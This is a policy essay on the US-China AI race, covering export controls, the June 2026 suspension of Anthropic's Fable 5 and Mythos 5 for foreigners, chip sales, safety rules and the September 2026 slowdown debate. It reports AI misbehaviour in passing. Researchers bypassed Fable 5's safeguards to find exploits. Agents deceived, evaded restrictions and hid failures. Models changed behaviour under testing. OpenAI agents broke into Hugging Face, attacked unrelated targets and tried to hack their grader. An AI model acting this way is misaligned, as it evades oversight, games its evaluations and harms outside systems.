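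Americans lost access too, although the order didn't cover them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model to find vulnerabilities they could have found with a Chinese one.

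On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Foreign users had gone nearly three weeks without Anthropic's best public model. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

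Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the US order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models as an escalation in Washington's use of export controls. European politicians called the order a "kill switch". The European Commission objected that it singled out foreigners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Austria wanted the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). Hosting the models in Europe would not have preserved access in June, because the order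 applied to an American company and depended on the user's nationality.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers these fears overblown. He describes the order as a hasty reaction to a security report and points out that a government could coerce its allies in less self-destructive ways than shutting down its most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its software for three weeks suffers the same disruption whatever the motive. Reiners also reports that Roberto Viola, a senior EU official, asked Washington to guarantee future access to American chips and models but got no commitment.

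### The choice in Nairobi, Jakarta and Berlin

A software developer in Nairobi may care most about price. A typical American subscription costs $20 a month, which over a year is about a tenth of Kenya's economic output per person, but less than half a percent of Germany's. American companies also offer free versions and cheaper plans, but a business that serves thousands of customers will usually outgrow them. With a Chinese open model, the business can choose among many hosts, and competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running the model. Only the developer and its licensed partners can sell a closed model. Chinese developers could still raise prices for later models by changing their licenses.

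A company in Jakarta may want a model that handles Indonesian and regional languages well, and open weights let local researchers improve one. The company should check a Chinese model's answers to political questions itself, because CAISI did not test in Indonesian. China's claims in the South China Sea overlap with waters near Indonesia's Natuna Islands, so an Indonesian schoolbook publisher has a practical reason to care how a Chinese model answers questions about maps.

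A company in Berlin faces stricter privacy rules. In June 2025 the city's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection. American services raise a milder version of the same problem. Under a 2008 surveillance law, American intelligence agencies have collected foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. A 2018 law lets American investigators demand data that American companies store abroad. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transatlantic data transfers, partly because Europeans had no adequate way to challenge American surveillance. A new agreement replaced it in 2023. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which some banks and law firms may find hard to accept.

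Europeans have more ways to contest American surveillance than Chinese surveillance, because American companies can fight orders in court and journalists can expose abuses. But the Berlin company could avoid both kinds of surveillance by running Qwen on a German company's servers. In that case a Chinese model would give it more privacy than an American one.

Executives from Siemens, Renault and the telephone company Orange said in June 2026 that they use a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026). Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen alongside Nvidia's open models. Keeping several models ready costs money because engineers have to test each one, but it makes a sudden ban or price increase much easier to survive.

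People in other countries tend to trust the United States more than China to regulate AI, though they trust the European Union more than either. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, the median was 37% for the United States, 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. The survey didn't ask whose models people would use, and it took place more than a year before the order against Anthropic. Even then, most people in a typical country did not say they trusted the United States to regulate AI well, which makes it harder to present an American lead as something the rest of the world wants.

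## Where the concerns conflict: chips, open models and foreign access

People have different reasons to care who leads in AI, and those reasons call for different kinds of lead. An American officer who plans for a war over Taiwan is better off if Chinese developers have fewer chips and weaker models. But a company in Berlin that wants a supplier it can keep is better off with a wide choice of good models that no government can switch off, and several of the best candidates are Chinese. The four main worries about a Chinese lead differ in a similar way.

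| Concern | Lead that matters | How long it must last | Would an American lead remove the danger? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Model capability, including unreleased models | Until users have installed repairs, often more than six months | No. It gives defenders warning, but attackers get similar models later | Faster repairs; limits on what AI agents may do |
| Military power | Capability that the armed forces have put into service | As long as a war over Taiwan is possible | Partly. A Chinese model can be good enough to do harm without being the best | Faster fielding; talks with Beijing about crises |
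| Democracy | Compute, and sales of AI abroad | Decades | Mostly not. Chinese police already have capable models, and American agencies need limits too | Surveillance laws; controls on surveillance exports |
| Dependence | Use abroad, and good open models | As long as people need new versions | For Americans, yes. Everyone else would depend on the United States instead | Running downloaded models; keeping several suppliers ready |

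Only cybersecurity depends mainly on having the best model, so a policy that helps with one concern can hurt another. For example, keeping a strong model secret gives defenders time to repair software, but it also prevents foreign customers from coming to rely on that model.

Officials who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would reject this table because they think the first country to reach AGI settles all four questions. For them, a lead in capability is worth almost any loss of foreign sales. Officials who expect decades of ordinary competition have more reason to care about foreign customers. The Biden and Trump administrations differed partly on this point. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, has called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer.

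### Selling chips to China

The Biden administration put capability first. It designed its October 2022 controls to deny China the best AI chips, and CNAS (2023) described the aim as keeping "as large a lead as possible over China". The controls worked less well than officials hoped. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. It also finds that officials relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data, a speed that manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable. In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the controls were supposed to allow.

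David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Their argument depends on the time and money it takes to move AI software written for one family of chips to another. If Chinese developers keep writing for Nvidia's chips, their models will also run best on Nvidia's chips when people use them abroad, in Jakarta for example. Huawei would also lose customers whose money and feedback would help it improve.

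Anthropic and other opponents of the sales reply that the same chips train Chinese models. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". In a 2025 debate reported in Mitchell's *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership*, a speaker said DeepSeek's chief executive had named chip bans, not money, as his company's problem.

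Trump first tightened and then loosened controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules, and in July it decided to allow them again. After meeting Xi later that year, Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. From January 2026 the Commerce Department reviewed applications to export the H200 case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

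Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

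Far fewer H200s seem to have arrived. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and roughly 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25 and announced in November that it had stopped shipping. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so 600,000 would cost far more than $2.4 billion. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in other quarters, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

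Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H200s could repeat the computation that trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Epoch AI estimates it, in about 17 days. They would need four years to repeat the much larger computation behind xAI's Grok 4. In principle, 600,000 chips could repeat Grok 4's computation in less than four weeks, although no company is likely to devote that many to one model. The first shipments are therefore enough to train a good model, and hundreds of thousands more chips would let Chinese companies work on the scale of the richest American developers. This strongly supports the opponents' claim about training.

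The evidence for Sacks's claim is weaker, because Beijing has refused much of what Washington offered. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved buyer could get up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By then Chinese chipmakers had taken much of the market. If Beijing is limiting its companies' purchases to avoid depending on American suppliers, offering more chips is unlikely to change its mind.

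Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing learned this lesson from American controls. The analyst Paul Triolo said in the 2025 debate that the controls had "forced Chinese companies to work together" and made them more competitive. Anthropic points out that Beijing's main chip programs began years before the controls. Both can be right, because Beijing already wanted its own chips, but Chinese companies had little commercial reason to buy worse domestic ones before 2022.

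Selling chips to China could even reduce the use of American technology in other countries. Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet domestic demand. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, American chips meet enough of that demand for Huawei and Alibaba to put older chips in data centers in poorer countries. If so, an H200 sold to a company in Shenzhen might free a Huawei chip for a data center in Jakarta. There is no sign yet of this happening on a large scale, and Beijing's restrictions make it less likely for now.

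The connection to the PLA is harder to trace. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all received approval to buy chips, and all are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers only after the Commerce Department had approved their licenses. The list records the Pentagon's judgment of a company and doesn't show where its chips go. Triolo goes too far in The Cairo Review when he describes China's leading developers as civilian companies with "little or no links to China's military", given how much of the PLA's AI work goes to private suppliers.

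Still, the PLA laboratory that asked for H100s in 2025 wanted only 16. The Commerce Department can't realistically track 16 chips out of several hundred thousand, and a smuggler could supply that many even if Nvidia sold none to China. Chip controls are much better suited to slowing Chinese frontier developers than to keeping a few chips from a military laboratory.

The controls have also hurt chip companies and their suppliers, and Triolo puts the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that foreign factories need, which exposed another American dependence on China. It is hard to say how much of this retaliation the United States could have avoided without the controls, since the two countries were also fighting over tariffs in 2025.

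Trump put foreign sales, tariff income and relations with Beijing ahead of the US lead in AI capability when he approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

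### Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting time over the internet on chips in another country. The Commerce Department had not treated cloud computing as an export, as Wise (2026) explains in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, train their best models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic.

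On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department control such remote access. All 22 votes against came from Republicans, and members had debated the bill for less than 14 minutes, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill would let the department act when remote use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. By May the Senate had not passed it.

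In November the administration acted by regulation instead. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several linked data centers. Those that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

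Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Three days later, Mast published the list of approved sales. Moolenaar's statement was literally true, because Nvidia has better chips than the H200. But the government was now restricting access to 760 chips in a place like Malaysia after approving 150,000 for Tencent, even if some of Tencent's were weaker models.

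Rented chips are, if anything, easier to control than chips sold to China. The owner of a data center can see who its customers are and cut them off, whereas US officials cannot switch off a chip that is already in China. But a rented chip trains a model just as well, so an official who cares only about the lead in capability has reason to restrict both rentals and sales.

The military case for the rule is weaker. Triolo doubts that any Chinese company with military ties would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud, because no government would allow it. The PLA could still benefit by downloading a model that a commercial company had trained abroad.

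The rule also makes American technology harder to buy. It adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that people there will pass the chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian data center company may therefore have to wait for a license while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. That gives Huawei a selling point in these countries, which works against Sacks's goal of having the world run on American technology.

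The administration itself appears divided. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

### Banning Chinese models at home

Some members of Congress want to keep Chinese models out of the United States altogether. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. The bill might have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A narrower bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Texas, New York and Virginia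 banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025.

The narrow bans impose little burden, since a tax office, for example, has sensitive data and can buy an American model. A general ban would also reduce the risks of hijacked agents, political slant and sudden changes in Chinese licenses, but it would impose costs on companies such as DoorDash that have built Chinese models into their own systems.

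American researchers would lose something too. They need a copy of Qwen to check it for a hidden trap, and CrowdStrike had to run R1 to find its odd behavior with requests about Tibet. Researchers who only need a good open model would lose less, since in Raschka's December figures the best American one was only about three months behind the best Chinese one.

A ban on Chinese models in American offices would do almost nothing to stop attackers. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban would not have protected those banks, and it would take the same kind of model away from American defenders.

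Enforcement would also be difficult. The committee compares Chinese models with drones from the Chinese company DJI, which became common in American police departments and on farms before the government moved to restrict new foreign-made drones in December 2025. A customs officer can recognize a drone, but can't see whether a product like Cursor contains a Chinese model.

Private companies could still legally use Chinese models in November 2026. The Trump administration had published test results critical of those models and encouraged American developers to release open models, but it had not imposed a general ban. The chairmen behind the House investigation warn strongly about dependence, yet the first of their five groups of recommendations is "Build the American Alternative", followed by "Know What Is Running". In practice, lawmakers and officials have so far put costs to American business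 ahead of the danger of dependence.

The Biden administration never had to make this choice, because it left office on the day R1 appeared. In 2024 its Commerce Department had recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. Officials were thinking mainly of American models then, such as Meta's Llama.

### Keeping the strongest American models from foreigners

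The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models put cybersecurity ahead of foreign access. Officials worried that military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse such models, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Two weeks later, the government partly relaxed the order, letting more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5.

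According to two unnamed people cited in CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration began in July to decide which organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve companies' releases.

Withholding a model limits misuse, particularly if its owner checks customers carefully. A rule based on nationality is less effective by itself, because spies can lie about theirs. The Chinese hackers who used Claude in 2025 pretended to work for security companies, and they would presumably have claimed to be American if that had helped them get access.

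Such a rule can also weaken the defense of American computers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, is Swedish, so under the June order he could not have used Mythos 5 to check software that Americans use every day. American organizations with access could have sent him reports, but maintainers already receive more than they can handle. Stricter limits on foreigners make Washington rely more on a small number of Americans to repair software that people everywhere write.

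There is little evidence that such a short order drove many buyers to Chinese suppliers. The bigger effect is probably on buyers' later decisions. Suppose an American model is worth $1 million a year more to a company than a Chinese model it could run itself, but suddenly losing access to the American model would cost it $5 million. The company should choose the Chinese model if it thinks the chance of losing access in any year is greater than one in five.

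If the company keeps a spare model ready, a cutoff might cost it only $1 million, so it could stay with the American supplier almost regardless of the risk. These figures are invented, but they suggest that most foreign customers will respond to the order by keeping a spare rather than leaving. The natural spare is an open-weight model, which will often be Chinese.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with easier treatment for 18 close allies, including Sweden. The license requirement covered only the weights, so foreigners could still have used a model running in an American data center. It was mainly meant to keep China from obtaining the weights, and it exempted open-weight models. The rule would also have limited how many advanced chips most other countries could buy, which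 angered governments and chip companies.

Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, including the control on model weights. Between those dates, it barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from two American models for a few weeks. That order was far harsher than Biden's rule, which would have been permanent but would have left most foreign users alone.

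### What each administration put first

Biden's officials generally put the lead in capability first and accepted that this would reduce sales and irritate allies. They made exceptions, such as the H20 chip, and they left office without stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Their approach makes most sense if AGI is near and would give its owner a decisive advantage. If AI spreads slowly, as earlier technologies did, they may have given up customers and influence for a lead that soon shrank to a few months.

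Trump's administration has usually put sales and use abroad first, and has turned to security after alarming events. The June order followed the discovery that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The November rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected only the timing, since Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had expected some of the changes.

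Congress has pressed more steadily for a lead in capability and military power, and Republicans have often led the effort against their own president's policy. Nine days after the House voted on remote access, its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would tighten controls on advanced chips and give Congress more oversight of sales, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The Commerce Department continued to approve H200 sales, but Beijing, rather than Congress, then kept most of those chips out of China.

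## Whether safety rules would cost America its lead

The Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to China, yet its officials often argue against strict safety rules on the grounds that China might catch up. They reason that rules would slow American developers, that China wouldn't slow down too, that the delay would be enough to lose the lead, and that losing it would be worse than anything the rules would prevent. Their conclusion follows only if all four claims are true.

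In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. Abiri finds this belief in both the United States and China. Vice President Vance expressed the American version in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

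### How much safety rules slow a developer

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on frontier AI, require fairly little. The largest developers must publish a safety policy and report serious incidents, and they must not retaliate against whistleblowers. Neither law makes a developer wait for a government license.

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such rules in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He assumed that developers would also have to test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. Two nonprofits that already do similar tests spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. He expected the next big training run to cost at least $25 billion, which would make the tests about 0.1% of the total. People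 at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the real cost closer to 1%. He added another 1% for rules that safety advocates might seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander put the American advantage in compute at ten to one. A 2% rise in costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He also equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. The table uses that estimate to convert costs into time, on the assumption that equal ratios of compute are always worth equal amounts of time.

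| Change | American compute advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | None |
| Safety rules that add 2% to costs | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 5 to 1 | 4 to 7 months |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | about 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

The third row is Alexander's worst case, and it would use up most or all of the present lead. The last row draws on a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the effects of letting Nvidia sell China a powerful chip then under discussion. The Chinese government has since kept out most of the chips that the US government approved, so the actual loss is probably much smaller. But the difference between the second row and the last is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were far off. An official who mainly wants to keep the capability lead should worry much more about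 chip sales than about safety tests.

Money is an imperfect measure of delay, however. A three-week test by outside experts costs almost nothing compared with a training run, but it still delays the developer by three weeks if the developer has to wait for the result. Current proposals also go further than the rules whose cost Alexander estimated. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", although he had supported them earlier because little else seemed possible.

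Abiri argues that good rules can speed companies up. After Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration more money and fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British program that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%. These cases show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the alternative American developers have in mind. Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, cost banks more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

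Rules on the use of AI may do more harm to American competitiveness than rules on frontier developers. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether their AI systems discriminated. Alexander thinks such requirements could discourage thousands of small organizations from using AI at all. If Ding is right that national power comes mainly from the spread of a technology, that would hurt America more than slowing its frontier developers. This is a reason to be careful about imposing paperwork on hospitals, but it doesn't justify exempting a handful of rich developers from safety tests.

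### Chinese rules and Chinese safety practice

Chinese developers already have to wait for regulators. Under rules issued in July 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while officials completed their assessment. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading models got through within weeks. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

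Six months of assessment is about as long as the entire American lead in 2026, yet Chinese developers went on to narrow the gap. One likely reason is that the assessment delays a finished model's public release but doesn't stop the company from training its next model in the meantime.

These rules make China a poor example of a country that advances quickly without regulation, but they mostly cover the content of a model's output. Chinese developers test for forbidden political content much more thoroughly than for dangerous abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused none of the British government's hacking tasks. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents built on Chinese models have also learned to deceive, get around restrictions and hide their failures, much as American ones have.

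The claim that China won't slow down is therefore too simple. The Party delays its own companies when it thinks their products threaten its control, and an AI system that nobody could control would threaten the Party too. The November article in *Qiushi* suggests that some Party theorists recognize this danger. But Beijing is unlikely to accept limits that appear designed to keep it in second place. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, a Chinese vice minister said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Abiri notes that meeting again was the only firm commitment in the summit's declaration, which both China and the United States supported.

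### An eleven-day pause and a lead of months

OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of a three-month lead and less than a twentieth of an eight-month one. Even a three-month pause would have used up the smaller lead only if Anthropic and Google had stopped too. America's lead depends on its most advanced company, so the country may lose nothing when a different one pauses.

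A rule that delayed every American developer by 11 days every three months would reduce the country's lead by 44 days a year. A three-month lead would last about two years, assuming that Chinese developers never paused and didn't depend on American progress.

Chinese developers depend a good deal on American work, so when American developers slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. If half of China's progress came from following American work, an 11-day American delay would shorten the lead by only about five or six days. This protection would weaken as Chinese developers came closer and had to make more of their own discoveries.

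The comparison would also change if AI took over most AI research. If research moved ten times faster than it does now, a developer that stopped for 11 days would lose 110 days of progress at today's pace. Supporters of the race framing can reasonably say that pauses would then set a developer back much further. But mistakes would also develop faster, leaving people a tenth of the usual time to notice them.

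Abiri objects more fundamentally that leads in AI disappear within months whatever the government does, so a country that gives up safety rules accepts lasting risks for a temporary advantage. Some of Abiri's evidence is weak, including the shrinking percentage gaps in Arena scores, because percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Even a short lead can also be useful, for example for fixing software flaws before attackers find them. But anyone who argues that a few weeks of testing would erase the lead can't also assume that it would last without the testing.

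### How racing could make AI more dangerous

The fourth claim, that losing the lead is worse than the risks the rules prevent, is the hardest to test. A rule that raises the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by half a point is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. Nobody knows the real chances. But people who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage are talking about systems powerful enough to overcome a nuclear state, which would also be extremely dangerous if their owner couldn't control them.

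Rendall and colleagues conclude that racing brings three dangers. The United States might lose the race, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of AI altogether, in which case it wouldn't matter much which country had been ahead.

That danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. During training, a developer rewards a model for what it does but can't easily see why it does it. A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is only to earn the reward may behave equally well until they face an unfamiliar situation. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior in response. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043, though these forecasts included systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

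A race leaves developers less time to work on this problem and encourages them to move staff and chips away from it. It also makes them more secretive, so outsiders are less likely to spot mistakes. When several developers are nearly tied, the least cautious one may determine how much risk everyone faces.

Abiri uses "mutually assured deregulation" to describe a race in which each country gives up its safeguards to get ahead, but neither gains an advantage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two developers could each save three months by skipping a safety test. Each has a 2% chance of losing control of its system with the test and a 10% chance without it. If only one skips the test, it gains three months on the other. If both skip it, they finish in the same order as before, but the chance that at least one loses control rises from about 4% to 19%.

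Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share what it learns about alignment with its rivals, rather than simply stop and hope, because no government benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research would help even if the two governments agreed on nothing else, although developers might object to sharing methods that also make their products better.

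The best recent evidence of the danger comes from American companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet. His own company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, but he says Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

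It is harder to show that the race with China caused any of this. Amodei blames commercial incentives for the pressure to cut corners, and OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google even if China stopped competing. An agreement with Beijing would remove an argument against rules for American companies, but it wouldn't replace those rules.

### Whether a large lead would buy time for safety

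Amodei accepts much of the case for both caution and staying ahead. He has written that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension with the need for democratic nations to stay ahead", as quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*. He proposes widening the American lead by restricting chips and distillation, so that American developers can slow down and still stay ahead. If China is close behind, each developer can say it has no time for another test.

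Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024. He wrote that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of it to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. The United States could spend a year on safety and still be six months ahead if it had an 18-month lead, but not if it had a three-month lead.

America's present lead is too short for this plan to give Amodei the time he wants. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead is only three to eight months. Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would barely be enough, and American developers would have to give up nearly all of it. A slowdown of that length almost certainly requires China to slow down too.

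Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leading country would use its extra time for safety. They point out that the Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. A president who believes that the winner takes everything might use a larger lead to go even faster. A national lead also doesn't give individual companies time to slow down. If Anthropic took six months for extra tests, OpenAI could overtake it, however far behind China was.

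American developers have sometimes used their time well. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could repair their software, and OpenAI paused for 11 days. Both delays were voluntary and fairly short. A lead makes longer delays possible, but laws or an enforceable agreement among the companies would make them much more likely.

Trying to enlarge the lead also makes cooperation with China harder. Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese officials have little reason to sign an agreement meant to keep their country behind. They might still accept limits that reduced a danger to China, particularly in return for something such as access to chips.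 Granting that access would mean giving up part of the policy intended to produce the lead.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

Support for a slowdown had been growing inside the AI companies for months. In June, Anthropic argued that one company stopping alone would only change who was ahead. A credible pause would need several leading companies in several countries to stop on the same terms and check on one another, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep growing its models at maximum speed for much longer.

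Amodei published his essay in the second week of September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety promises.
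2. Companies in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs the government's help, because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk also supported the call, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

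Trump replied on September 13 that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but said that "negative forces" were warning about things that wouldn't happen. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he gave no details of any rules. He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

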